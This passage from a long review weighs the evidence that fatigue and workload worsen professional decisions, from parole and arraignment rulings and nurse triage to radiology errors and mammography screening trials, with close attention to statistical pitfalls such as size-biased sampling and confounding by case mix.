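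Andersson and colleagues summarised the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ratio depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis allows. For the urgency ratings during the overlap, the researchers modelled the possible effects as a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, although ratings can differ by at most 4. Most of the effects it allows are impossible, so the hypothesis is bound to predict badly. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, close to the effect the researchers had planned to detect, the Bayes factor for that test is about 1.4 in favour of fatigue, which is almost no evidence either way. The intervals are a better guide, and they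 show that any effect on the ratings was small.

The Swedish and Scottish results are similar for hours on shift but differ for breaks. In both studies, nurses near the end of a shift decided much like nurses who had just arrived, which the Swedish study tested by comparing nurses whose shifts overlapped. The Scottish change between breaks is about d = 0.22, larger than any value in the Swedish intervals. That change may reflect a busy line rather than fatigue. The Swedish comparison around breaks, in turn, may have involved nurses who were about equally rested, because the rules required only five closely spaced calls on each side of a break, and a nurse could have had another pause an hour before it.

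### Prescriptions, and a count of significant results

Many studies of clinicians use the time of day as a stand-in for fatigue. *Assessing decision fatigue in general practitioners prescribing decisions* (Maier, 2024) found that Australian family doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as the day went on, and less likely to prescribe statins and osteoporosis drugs. These results held in a confirmatory analysis, but an effect for benzodiazepines did not. Opioid prescribing did not change significantly.

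Fatigue could explain changes in both directions, since a tired doctor may find it easier to prescribe antibiotics than to explain why they won't help, and easier to put off discussing long-term treatment. But someone who comes in at 5 p.m. after work with a sore throat is also a different patient from a pensioner who comes in at 10 a.m. to discuss her bones. The Swedish advice line shows how time of day can mislead. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues say they could have presented this in good faith as decision fatigue, but they think the kinds of calls and the opening hours of local clinics are a likelier explanation. The difference between tired and fresh nurses nearly vanished when both took calls at the same hour.

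In the review by Maier and colleagues, 45% of the quantitative tests found a significant effect. If decision fatigue did not exist and researchers published every test, only about 5% should have been significant, so chance alone cannot explain the figure. But the review deserves less weight as evidence of decision fatigue because differences between patients seen early and late in the day can also produce a significant result in study after study, and a larger sample only makes that result more significant.

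A shift towards easier decisions can also support the hypothesis without showing that any patient received worse care. Allan and colleagues, for instance, could not tell whether the extra referrals in Scotland were inappropriate. They mention two studies that come closer to measuring errors, though these also compare patients seen at different times. In one, doctors found fewer polyps in afternoon colonoscopies than in morning ones. In the other, doctors prescribed more unnecessary antibiotics towards the end of a clinic session.

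A count of significant results also doesn't show how large the effects are. The table gives the main ones as d, converted with the method that Glöckner used for the parole rulings. A positive d means a change in the direction that decision fatigue predicts.

| Comparison | Change | d |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli parole hearings, early and late in a session (newer data) | 60% to 30% granted | 0.7 |
| Arkansas arraignments, start and end of a session (Hemrajani and Hobert) | 30% to 18% dismissed | 0.37 |
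| Scottish nurses, just after one break and just before the next (Allan and colleagues) | 75.4% to 82.0% referred | 0.22 |
| City arraignments, 10 a.m. and 1 p.m. (Shroff and Vamvourellis) | 6 points fewer released | about 0.14 |
| City arraignments, half an hour before and after lunch (Shroff and Vamvourellis) | 0.5 points more released after lunch | 0.01 |
| Swedish nurses at the same hour, late and early in their shifts (Andersson and colleagues) | slightly higher urgency ratings | 0.05 |
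| Swedish nurses, before and after a break (Andersson and colleagues) | slightly lower urgency ratings before the break | −0.04 |

The effects are smallest in the last three comparisons, where tired and rested people also decided the most similar cases. The jobs differ too, so study design may not be the only reason. But a strong, general effect of decision fatigue should not almost disappear when cases are carefully matched.

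Shroff and Vamvourellis still believe decision fatigue is real, because they find it unlikely that all the earlier field studies are wrong. They wrote this before the Swedish results came out. Many of the earlier studies also compare different times of day, so they could share the same flaw.

### Does deciding use up a mental resource?

The usual theory behind decision fatigue is ego depletion. *Time-of-day changes in physician clinical decision making* describes it as the idea that self-control is a resource that tires with use, like a muscle. Psychologists test the theory by giving people two tasks in a row. One group starts with a task that demands self-control, and the other starts with an easier version. The theory predicts that the first group will do worse on the second task.

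In 2016 Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues published a replication in which independent laboratories all followed the same written procedure. According to Allan and colleagues, it found no evidence of the effect. Committing to one procedure addresses a common weakness of the earlier literature, because laboratories cannot choose the analysis that gives the best result or leave failed attempts unpublished. Roy Baumeister, who had proposed the theory with colleagues in 1998, and Kathleen Vohs disputed the result in a commentary called *Misguided effort with elusive implications*. Shroff and Vamvourellis note that reviews of the laboratory research reach conflicting conclusions.

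The replication removes the main reason to expect that hearing cases for four hours affects a judge, but it doesn't show that there is no effect, because a laboratory task lasts only minutes. A researcher who finds that approvals fall during a session can no longer cite a well-established laboratory effect as the probable cause, and has to rule out changes in the cases more thoroughly.

A rival account holds that people who work for a long time can still make the effort but become less willing to. Allan and colleagues favour it, partly because of an earlier study of nurses' fatigue during 12-hour shifts. How tired the nurses felt depended on how much reward and control they perceived in their work, but not consistently on how much energy they had spent or how demanding the work was. If this account is right, an incentive or a change of task might help as much as a rest. But Allan and colleagues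 point out that both accounts predict that performance declines during uninterrupted work and can recover after breaks. The bail judges' decisions showed no such recovery after lunch, which is a problem for both accounts.

### Does a decision depend on the one before?

Judges may also react to their own recent rulings. People who have seen a coin land on heads four times often feel that tails is due, although the odds have not changed. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) applies this idea to asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. A judge who expects good and bad cases to alternate will hesitate to grant several requests in a row, even when several good cases happen to arrive together. She will then get some decisions wrong even if she is well rested.

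The gambler's fallacy, which Hemrajani and Hobert mention as a possible explanation for the decline in Arkansas, does not fit it well. Suppose a judge would dismiss 30% of charges on their merits but never dismisses two in a row, which is an extreme form of the fallacy. She dismisses the first charge of the session 30% of the time. She can dismiss the second only if she did not dismiss the first, so its dismissal rate is 70% of 30%, or 21%. The rate for the third is about 24%, and the rate soon settles at 23%. Nearly all of the fall comes at the second charge, within minutes of the start, and the rate never gets down to 18%. A judge with a milder form of the habit would show a smaller fall.

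A quota, the other possibility Hemrajani and Hobert mention, could also produce a gradual decline. A judge who feels she should dismiss no more than about ten charges in a morning will become stricter as she approaches ten. Data on the order of cases could distinguish a quota from fatigue. A driver's chances late in the morning would depend on how many earlier drivers the judge let off if she had a quota, but on how many she had heard if she was tired. Hemrajani and Hobert leave this test to future work. Shroff and Vamvourellis could not have run it on the bail hearings, because they had only a random sample and did not know which case came just before another.

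The Israeli parole judges tended to follow one favourable ruling with another, the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. Their rulings within a session are therefore not independent. If a judge's lenient or strict mood lasts for several cases, 20 rulings from one morning provide less evidence about the effect of case order than 20 rulings from 20 different mornings. An analysis that treats the rulings as independent will make a chance decline in favourable rulings look more certain than it is.

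## Do radiologists make more errors on busy shifts?

Unlike courts and advice lines, radiology departments can count at least some of their staff's errors. Three research groups have compared these errors with how much the radiologist read that day, and all three found that errors tend to come from busier shifts.

Ivanovic, Paydar and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Shift Volume on Neuroradiology Diagnostic Errors*, collected 654 reports with errors made between 2014 and 2020 by neuroradiologists (who read scans of the brain, spine, head and neck) at an American academic hospital. The neuroradiologists read an average of 46.58 CT or MRI examinations on shifts with an error, compared with 34.09 on shifts without a documented error.

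The gap was wider at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely for hospitals. In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) analysed 2,922,377 examinations from 2015, in which later reviewers had found 4,294 major discrepancies (0.15%). Shifts with a discrepancy averaged 118.96 examinations, compared with 67.60 for all shifts.

Kasalak and colleagues in Groningen, the Netherlands, studied 49 CT scans whose reports carried a later note about an error. Allegretto reports in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* that the radiologists' workload averaged 121% of normal on the days they read those scans (P = 0.008). According to Radiology Business, the researchers compared each radiologist's workload with that radiologist's own daily average, so the result can't simply come from radiologists who always read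 a lot and also make more errors.

### A constant error rate would look much the same

Because of size-biased sampling, a busy shift is more likely to contain an error even when the error rate is constant. Suppose a department has five shifts of 20 studies and five of 60, and its radiologists make one error per 100 studies. The small shifts contain 100 studies and one error in total, and the large shifts contain 300 studies and three errors. The average shift has 40 studies, but the average for shifts with errors, counting each shift once per error, is (20 + 60 + 60 + 60) / 4 = 50 studies.

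The size of the bias depends only on how much shift volume varies relative to its mean. If the error rate is constant, the expected number of errors in a shift is proportional to its number of studies, N. The average shift volume across errors is then the sum of N² divided by the sum of N. This equals the ordinary average multiplied by 1 + CV², where CV is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the example, the standard deviation is 20 and the mean is 40, so CV is 0.5 and the average across errors is 50, which is 25% above the ordinary average.

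The predictions in the table come from applying this formula to the published averages and standard deviations, and not from the studies themselves.

| Comparison | Baseline average | Standard deviation | Predicted for error shifts if the error rate is constant | Observed on error shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroradiology, studies per shift (Ivanovic and colleagues) | 34.1 | 18.6 | 44.2 | 46.6 |
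| Teleradiology, examinations per shift (Hanna and colleagues) | 67.6 | 60.2 | 121.3 | 119.0 |

In neuroradiology, shifts with errors averaged 12.5 more studies than shifts without errors. Size bias alone would produce a gap of about 10 studies, or 81% of that difference. This estimate is probably too low, because the formula should use the average for all shifts, and the published baseline leaves out shifts with errors. Including them would raise the predicted average for shifts with errors to about 45.6 studies.

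In teleradiology, size bias accounts for the whole gap. The observed figure is slightly below the prediction, perhaps because a shift with two discrepancies counts only once. The averages would have been almost the same if the radiologists had been equally accurate on every shift.

The Dutch result is harder to check, because neither Allegretto nor Radiology Business reports how much workload varied from day to day. Size bias alone would produce a 21% excess if the coefficient of variation were 0.46. That is plausible, since the coefficient was 0.55 in the neuroradiology department and 0.89 at the teleradiology company. If Kasalak and colleagues used a t-test, their P value also implies a standard deviation of about 53 percentage points on error days, which is consistent with a coefficient near 0.46. But workloads are steadier in some places. In *Reflections on training and management of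 junior radiologists*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied a Shanghai hospital where the coefficient was only 0.23 to 0.27, so size bias there would produce an excess of just 5–7%.

The same caution applies to shift length. Health Imaging reports that in the teleradiology data, shifts with a discrepancy lasted 8.97 hours on average, against 7.98 hours for shifts without one. If discrepancies occurred at a constant rate per hour, the formula would give an average of 8.85 hours for shifts with a discrepancy. The abstract of *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy* instead gives 8.97 hours as the average time into the shift when errors happened. Health Imaging's version is more likely, because errors could average nine hours into a shift only if nearly all of them came at the very end of long shifts.

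In both accounts, discrepancies peak after the tenth hour. This could reflect fatigue, but neither account gives the number of scans radiologists read each hour, which is needed to calculate the error rate per scan.

### Comparing examinations instead of shifts

Busy shifts include more examinations, so they would produce more errors even if the error rate were constant. Researchers can avoid this size bias by comparing examinations with errors to examinations without, because at a constant error rate both are equally likely to come from a busy shift.

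Ivanovic's group made this comparison in a case-control study at the same hospital. According to Imaging Technology News' *New data suggests diagnostic errors in neuroradiology were associated with longer interpretation* (2023), they chose up to two error-free examinations for each one with an error, matching them by radiologist and type of examination. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology* puts the totals at 564 examinations with errors and 1,019 without. The examinations with errors came from shifts averaging 50 studies, and the others from shifts averaging 45.4. (Diagnostic Imaging calls these figures minutes, evidently by mistake.)

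The 45.4 is close to the 44 to 46 studies that the formula predicts for an ordinary examination in this department. Comparing examinations instead of shifts shrinks the gap from 12.5 studies to 4.6. The remaining gap can't come from a few error-prone radiologists who also read the most, because the researchers matched by radiologist.

In a model that included several factors at once, the odds ratio for an error was 1.27 for higher shift volume, 1.18 for longer interpretation time and 1.69 for weekend work. Imaging Technology News does not give the increase in volume that the 1.27 refers to, but the averages allow a rough estimate of the effect. If volumes varied about as much as in the earlier comparison, with a standard deviation of around 22 studies, the difference of 4.6 studies between the averages corresponds to about 10% higher odds of an error for every ten extra studies in the shift.

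Examinations with errors took an average of 16.3 minutes to interpret, compared with 14.8 for the others. This doesn't show that a radiologist would make fewer errors by reading the same scan faster. Difficult scans both take longer and produce more errors. The recorded times also include telephone calls and other interruptions, because the researchers measured the minutes since the radiologist had finished the previous report.

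Volume and interpretation time were associated with errors on weekdays but not at weekends. Ivanovic's group acknowledged that the weekend sample was smaller, but thought the difference was real because the weekend odds ratios were also lower. Only about 115 of the errors occurred at weekends, so those odds ratios could easily be low by chance. The researchers also did not examine shift length, although weekend shifts at this hospital lasted up to 12 hours and evening shifts only six.

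Comparing two kinds of error also largely cancels out size bias. In the 2023 shift comparison, 84% of errors were perceptual, meaning the radiologist did not notice the abnormality. The rest were mostly interpretive, meaning the radiologist saw it but misjudged it. Perceptual errors came from shifts averaging 49.50 studies and interpretive errors from shifts averaging 43.26. These figures don't quite fit the overall average of 46.58, which should be about 48.5 if 84% of errors were perceptual. At that average, size bias would still explain about 70% of the gap between shifts with and without errors.

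*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* reports a similar contrast. Radiologists who made perceptual errors were reading 6.01 cases an hour, while those who made interpretive errors were reading 5.03. The perceptual errors also came later in the shift, around the 24th case rather than the 18th. Load may therefore affect noticing more than judgement. However, interpretive errors were about twice as likely with MRI as with CT. If MRI scans take longer to read, the mix of scans could explain the difference in pace even if hurrying had no effect. Comparing types of error also can't show whether busy radiologists make more errors in total.

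### Errors per thousand studies

The most direct way to remove size bias is to divide errors by the number of studies, as Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024) did in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* with 643 errors from the same database. The department recorded 2.36 errors per 1,000 studies overall, with 1.59 on shifts of up to 26 studies and 2.58 on larger ones. The odds of an error in any one study were therefore 63% higher on the larger shifts. Because the three papers from this hospital share a database, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

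At these rates, a shift of 52 studies would produce more than three times as many recorded errors as a shift of 26. Doubling the number of studies accounts for a factor of two, so only the remaining factor of 1.6 could reflect worse reading.

The cutoff of 26 is less certain than the difference in rates, because the researchers used the data to choose it. They tried every possible cutoff and kept the one that separated the groups most significantly, then repeated the search in larger steps for three and four groups.

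| Number of groups | Recorded errors per 1,000 studies, by shift volume |
|---|---|
| Two | up to 26 studies: 1.59; 27 or more: 2.58 |
| Three | up to 19: 1.34; 20–28: 1.88; 29 or more: 2.60 |
| Four | up to 24: 1.59; 25–66: 2.44; 67–90: 3.03; 91 or more: 2.07 |

A search like this always returns a dividing line, even if the error rate rises smoothly. It also tends to exaggerate the difference, since it favors lines where chance has widened the gap. The association itself is probably not an artifact of the search. The published rates imply that about 96 of the 643 errors came from shifts of up to 26 studies, which puts the two rates more than four standard errors apart. That gap would remain statistically significant after a correction for testing a hundred possible lines.

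Ivanovic and colleagues nevertheless recommend a limit of between 19 and 26 studies per shift. The difference between shifts of up to 19 studies and shifts of 20–28 was not statistically significant (P = 0.10), so their data give little reason to prefer the lower limit. They also overstate the benefit twice. The error rate of 3.03 on shifts of 67–90 studies is 126% higher than 1.34, not 226% as they write, and going from 2.36 to 1.34 would cut errors by 43%, not 57%. Even 43% assumes that volume causes the whole difference.

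A limit on studies per shift also doesn't account for the shift's length. Reading 26 studies requires a rate of more than four an hour in a six-hour evening shift, but only about two an hour in a 12-hour weekend shift. British guidance from 2012 and Japanese guidance from 2022, both of which Ivanovic and colleagues cite, set limits per hour instead. Kasalak and colleagues prefer to compare each radiologist with their own usual output, because radiologists differ in how much they can read. But a radiologist who is overloaded every day would look normal by that measure.

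Error rates per study don't account for other differences between busy and quiet shifts. Ivanovic and colleagues did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans. They suspect that busy shifts contain more simple examinations, such as normal head CTs, and fewer complicated MRIs. If so, the true effect of workload is larger than the figures suggest. They also lacked complete information on which radiologist read each study, so the 2024 comparison is partly between faster and slower readers. The case-control study handles both problems better and also found an association between volume and errors.

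A more serious concern is that errors from busy shifts may be more likely to be detected. Ivanovic and colleagues mention published rates of major errors in radiology of 20 to 60 per 1,000, while their department recorded 2.36 per 1,000, so it may have found only 4% to 12% of its errors. If it found 5% of the errors from quiet shifts and 8% of those from busy ones, that would produce the entire difference between 1.59 and 2.58, even if radiologists made errors at the same rate on both.

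Some of the errors were found when neuroradiologists reviewed examinations that a computer had picked at random. Each had to review three per clinical shift, and a scan had the same chance of being picked whether its shift was busy or quiet. Other errors were found because someone noticed the mistake and added a correction to the report. Doctors might notice mistakes sooner in hospital patients than in outpatients, but the emergency and inpatient share was only slightly higher among examinations with errors (63.7%) than among the controls (59.9%), which makes this source of bias less likely. An analysis of the randomly selected examinations alone would be more convincing, though it would include fewer errors.

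### Studies that found no clear effect

*Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 993 overnight scans at a hospital in Nottingham. Residents, who are doctors training in radiology, wrote the first reports. A consultant reviewed every report the next morning, so finding an error didn't depend on someone happening to notice it. Consultants disagreed with some part of 144 reports (14.5%), and in 56 cases the difference could have changed the patient's treatment.

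Discrepancy rates did not differ significantly from hour to hour (P = 0.37) and did not rise steadily through the night. The hour before midnight had the most discrepancies, 20, but it was also the busiest, with 135 scans over the three weeks. Its discrepancy rate, 14.8%, was almost the same as the overall rate.

With so few scans in each hour, this test could easily miss a real effect. Grouping the hours gives a stronger test. In the six busiest hours, from 9 p.m. to 3 a.m., consultants disagreed with 100 of 635 reports (15.7%). In the other seven hours, they disagreed with 44 of 358 (12.3%). The difference is 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to about 8 points. That range includes no effect, but also a relative increase nearly as large as the one in the American neuroradiology data.

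Wu and colleagues studied a larger sample of 8,338 emergency reports by 14 junior radiologists. Senior radiologists corrected 23.4% of them, about a hundred times the error rate in the American database. The American radiologists were more experienced, but a gap that wide must also reflect what each hospital counted as an error and how thoroughly it checked for errors. One department's error rate is therefore a poor guide to another's.

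Day shifts were busier than night shifts, at 26.1 reports an hour against 20.2, but their correction rate was not significantly higher (25.1% against 21.9%, P = 0.24). Corrections fell from 28.9% in the first part of day shifts to 22.2% in the second, and from 22.9% to 19.0% on night shifts. Workload fell too, which at first sight suggests that a slower pace helps.

The sizes of the changes don't fit that explanation well, though. During the day, the pace fell by about a fifth and the correction rate by 6.7 percentage points. At night, the pace fell by two thirds, from 30.1 to 10.3 reports an hour, but the correction rate fell by only 3.8 points. The first parts of the day and night shifts had almost the same pace, yet their correction rates differed by 6 points. Something other than pace must matter, and Wu and colleagues suggest interruptions, which are more common during the day. They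 also raise the possibility that the senior radiologists grew tired and found fewer of the juniors' mistakes, in which case the fall in corrections wouldn't mean that the juniors were reading better.

A third study concerned radiographers, who take X-rays and at some hospitals add a preliminary comment for the emergency doctors. *Workload as a predictor of radiographer preliminary image evaluation accuracy* (Brown, Burck and Neep, 2024) compared 1,152 comments at a hospital in Queensland with the radiologists' later reports. Accuracy was not significantly related to the department's hourly workload (P = 0.136). It was always below 85% in hours with more than seven examinations, but it was sometimes that low in quieter hours too.

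The department's workload is a poor guide to how busy each radiographer was. The hospital usually had one radiographer at night, two during the day and three in the evening. The number of examinations rose by nearly half from night to day, and again from day to evening, so each radiographer had, if anything, about a quarter less to do during the day or evening than at night.

Brown and colleagues also counted a missing comment as a failure, which makes their accuracy figures harder to interpret. Accuracy was only 82% between 5 and 6 p.m., but in five of the 48 sampled cases the radiographer had left no comment, and in one had marked the case "unsure". In the other 42 cases, the radiographers were wrong in the equivalent of 2.5. Busy staff may skip optional comments before their judgement gets worse, though the missing comments would still matter to the emergency doctor.

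These three studies don't show that load is harmless, because all of them could have missed an effect as small as the best estimate from the case-control data, about 10% higher odds of an error for every ten extra imaging studies. That estimate comes from a single American department. Experiments that vary reading speed or fatigue can test the cause more directly than hospital records can.

### Do people who read more cases a year read them better?

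A neuroradiologist who reads 35 studies a shift and works 200 shifts a year reads 7,000 studies a year. If her department limits shifts to 19 studies and gives her no extra shifts, she reads 3,800. The limit may make some of her shifts less hurried, but it also cuts her practice at reading studies by nearly half.

Breast screening is useful for studying workload because many radiologists do the same task. In *Influence of Annual Interpretive Volume on Screening Mammography Performance in the United States* (2011), Buist, Anderson and colleagues compared how many mammograms each radiologist read in one year with his or her performance in the next. The study covered 120 radiologists and about 784,000 screening mammograms. Radiologists with the lowest volumes raised more false alarms, but sensitivity did not differ significantly with total volume. Higher-volume radiologists therefore seemed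 somewhat better at telling healthy women from women with cancer, mainly because they recalled fewer healthy women.

Radiologists who read mostly screening mammograms raised fewer false alarms than those who read a larger share of diagnostic ones, but they also caught a smaller share of cancers. Doctors order diagnostic mammograms when a woman has a symptom or an abnormal screening result. The difference looks more like a higher threshold for flagging a possible cancer than greater skill, and it suggests that reading many routine cases can't entirely replace experience with difficult ones.

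High-volume readers may do better for reasons other than practice. Departments may give more work to their best readers, and people who find the task hard may give it up. This could also explain why radiologists who read more chest X-rays were more skilled in the American pneumonia data. Years in the job are a poor substitute for annual volume. Dean and colleagues found no significant difference between residents at different stages of training, and in Shanghai the junior radiologists with 13 years' experience needed more corrections than those with four years or less. But Wu and colleagues had only a few people at each level, and radiologists who are still junior after 13 years may be unusual.

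Practice can make a radiologist more accurate over the year even if she makes more errors on overloaded days. An analysis that doesn't separate these effects can get the direction of the workload effect wrong. Suppose one radiologist reads 8,000 cases a year, mostly on busy days, and another reads 2,000, mostly on quiet days. If the first is more accurate because of practice, pooling their cases could make it look as if busy days reduce errors.

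| | Errors on quiet days | Errors on busy days |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 8,000 cases a year | 40 in 1,000 (4%) | 350 in 7,000 (5%) |
| Radiologist with 2,000 cases a year | 120 in 1,500 (8%) | 50 in 500 (10%) |
| Both together | 160 in 2,500 (6.4%) | 400 in 7,500 (5.3%) |

Both radiologists make more errors on busy days, but their combined error rate is lower on those days because the more practised radiologist reads most of the cases. Matching by radiologist, as Ivanovic's group did, keeps this difference in practice from distorting the comparison, since a radiologist has had almost the same amount of practice on a quiet Tuesday as on a busy Wednesday. For the same reason, such a comparison can't show how a radiologist's skill would change if her caseload stayed low for years.

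## What happens when radiologists' speed, fatigue or reading order is changed on purpose?

Experimenters can avoid the problems with hospital records by testing the same radiologists, both rested and tired, on scans with a known right answer.

### Before and after a day's work

Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010), in *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, tested 20 fully trained radiologists and 20 residents. Each reader looked for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before any clinical work and once after a day of it. Half of the sets showed a fracture. The readers' average area under the curve, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after it.

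The curve shows what share of fractures a reader catches, and what share of healthy bones she wrongly flags, at every decision threshold. The area under it is the chance that, given one X-ray with a fracture and one without, the reader finds the one with the fracture more suspicious. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. In 100 such pairs, readers would have ranked about 88 correctly before work and 85 after it. Because the area covers all thresholds, becoming more reluctant to report fractures doesn't by itself lower it.

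Krupinski told Diagnostic Imaging that the difference was small, about 4%. That figure is the change in the area under the ROC curve, and misses may have increased by more. If readers' impressions follow the normal curves of signal detection theory, d′, a measure of how well they tell fractures from healthy bones, fell from about 1.7 to 1.5. A reader who wrongly flags 10% of healthy bones would then miss 34% of fractures before a day's work and 42% after it, an increase of about a quarter.

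After work, the readers' eyes focused less accurately and they reported more fatigue. But as Taylor-Phillips and Stinton point out, Krupinski and colleagues did not test whether the most tired readers lost the most accuracy, so eye strain is only a plausible cause of the lost accuracy. The study also can't show whether accuracy fell within a session, because readers saw 30 easier cases first and 30 harder ones afterwards, according to *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time*.

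A follow-up study, *Do Long Radiology Workdays Impact Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012), tested how well readers found small lung growths on chest CT scans, which they scroll through. Readers were again less accurate after a day's work (P = 0.0246), although they searched for as long as before. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton report that accuracy fell from 79% to 75% among the 22 residents but did not fall among the 22 fully trained radiologists.

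A third experiment found no effect of fatigue on the detection of major fractures in patients with multiple injuries. The area under the curve was 0.945 for 20 radiologists who had worked for eight hours and 0.944 for 20 rested ones from earlier studies. The experiment compared different people, which is a weaker test than comparing the same people rested and tired, and major fractures may be too obvious for tired readers to overlook. The experiments suggest that an ordinary working day has a modest effect, mainly on subtle findings and less experienced readers.

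### After a night shift

The effect of a night shift seems to be larger. In *The Effects of Fatigue from Overnight Shifts on Radiology Search Patterns* (2018), Hanna, Zygmont and colleagues tested five senior radiologists and seven residents on 20 bone X-rays, 15 of which showed a fracture, and tracked their eye movements. Each reader took the test at 4 p.m. on a normal working day and at 8 a.m. after a nine-hour night shift. The researchers varied which session came first.

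The average area under the curve was 0.926 in the afternoon and 0.806 after the night shift, and 11 of the 12 readers did worse after the shift. Across all readers, misses rose from 56 to 72 out of 180 fractures, and false alarms rose from 4 to 7 out of 60 healthy X-rays. Calculated from these counts, d′ fell from about 2.0 to about 1.4 while the decision threshold barely changed, so the readers had become less able to recognise fractures.

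The size of the drop is less certain than its direction. Each reader saw only five X-rays without a fracture, so rating one of them as more suspicious than every X-ray with a fracture would lower that reader's area by 0.2. The comparison shows how much worse readers are after a night shift than at 4 p.m., near the end of a normal day, when Krupinski's group would have counted them as already tired. Part of the difference probably comes from lost sleep and the body clock.

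The readers had no time limit and spent longer on each X-ray after the night shift (35.9 seconds on average, against 24.8), but the extra time did not make up for their fatigue. They took longer to first look at the fracture, and their eyes rested on the fractures they missed for only 0.55 seconds, compared with 0.69 seconds in the afternoon.

Hanna and colleagues contrast their own readers' slowdown with a study by Burling and colleagues, in which radiologists near the end of a working day read their last five CT scans of the colon 29% faster than their first five. They suggest that sleepy people slow down while people who want to go home speed up, although their own readers may have taken more care because they knew someone was watching. A manager therefore can't use time per case to tell who is tired.

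### Reading at twice the speed

Applied Radiology's *The tradeoff dilemma* describes a pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) in which five experienced radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty at twice that speed. They made major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and in 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed (P = 0.032).

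Major misses were about 2.7 times as common at double speed. With so few scans, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1.1 to 6.3 times, even if all 120 readings are treated as independent. They weren't quite independent, because they came from only five radiologists. Four of the five made more major misses at the faster speed. If speed made no difference and each radiologist was equally likely to do better or worse, four or more would do worse about 19% of the time.

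The radiologists also read different scans at the two speeds, so one set may have been slightly harder despite the matching. A count of major misses can't show whether they became worse at telling abnormal from normal or needed stronger evidence before reporting a finding. The result makes it likely that halving the time for a complicated scan is harmful, but it is weak evidence about the effect of reading 10% or 20% faster. Misses might rise steadily with speed, or only once radiologists have too little time to look at the whole scan.

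Sokolovskaya and colleagues recommended a larger study at several hospitals. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. That study apparently looked back at past reports, so it has the usual problem that harder scans take longer to read, and it doesn't refute the experiment.

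### Reading a million mammograms in two orders

In the English breast screening programme, two readers independently examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group of readers decides. The mammograms come in batches of about 35 women, and both readers normally start with the same woman, so any drop in their attention towards the end of a batch affects the same women.

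Suppose that, of every 100 cancers, every reader would catch 80 and no reader would catch 10. The other 10 are borderline, and readers catch them only in the first half of a batch. If both readers go through the batch in the same order, they catch the same 5 borderline cancers and miss the same 5, so together they find 85. If one reader starts from the other end, one of them is still fresh when reading each borderline cancer, so together they find 90, provided that the third reader sides with whoever saw the cancer.

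*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports a trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read by two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so a reader working backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

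Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women in the opposite-order group and 0.87% in the same-order group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014), describes a study designed to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 points. The interval excludes a gain that large. The two readers disagreed about equally often in both groups, although opposite orders should have produced more disagreements if each reader's attention faded.

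Readers did not follow the assigned order for some women, including 13% of those in the opposite-order group. At 30 of the centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, which could have hidden a benefit. But the result was the same at the 16 centres where the second reader could not see it.

Comparing the same reading order with opposite orders is a less sensitive test of fading attention than the size of the comparison suggests. Suppose two readers each have a 90% chance of catching any cancer in the first half of a batch and an 80% chance in the second, and they miss cancers independently of each other. Together they would find 97.5% of cancers if they read in the same order and 98% if they read in opposite orders. Even a trial of a million women would be too small to detect that gain, although each reader alone misses twice as many cancers in the second half.

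In an exploratory analysis after the trial, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also ran a more direct test by following one reader through the batch. The first reader's odds of detecting a cancer were almost the same for the 40th woman as for the first (odds ratio 0.987, 95% interval 0.929 to 1.048), but the share of women the reader wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%.

Part of that fall came from differences between the women. Adjusting for age and previous screening reduced the estimated decline in the odds of recall from 17% to 11%. One possible reason for these differences is that only long batches have a 40th case, and long batches may come from places where women's ages and screening histories are different.

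### Does attention fade over 200 mammograms?

A batch takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but readers often go straight on to the next one. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the timestamp of each decision in the trial to join batches into longer sessions. A session ended when the reader had entered no decision for 20 minutes. They also used records of cancers found in the three years after screening to estimate how many cancers readers had missed.

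The recall rate fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.69% for the 100th woman and 3.24% for the 200th. In a programme that screens 2 million women a year, the difference between 4.66% and 3.24% is 28,400 recalls. Average reading time also fell, from 73.7 to 55.1 seconds per woman. Neither sensitivity nor the cancer detection rate clearly changed.

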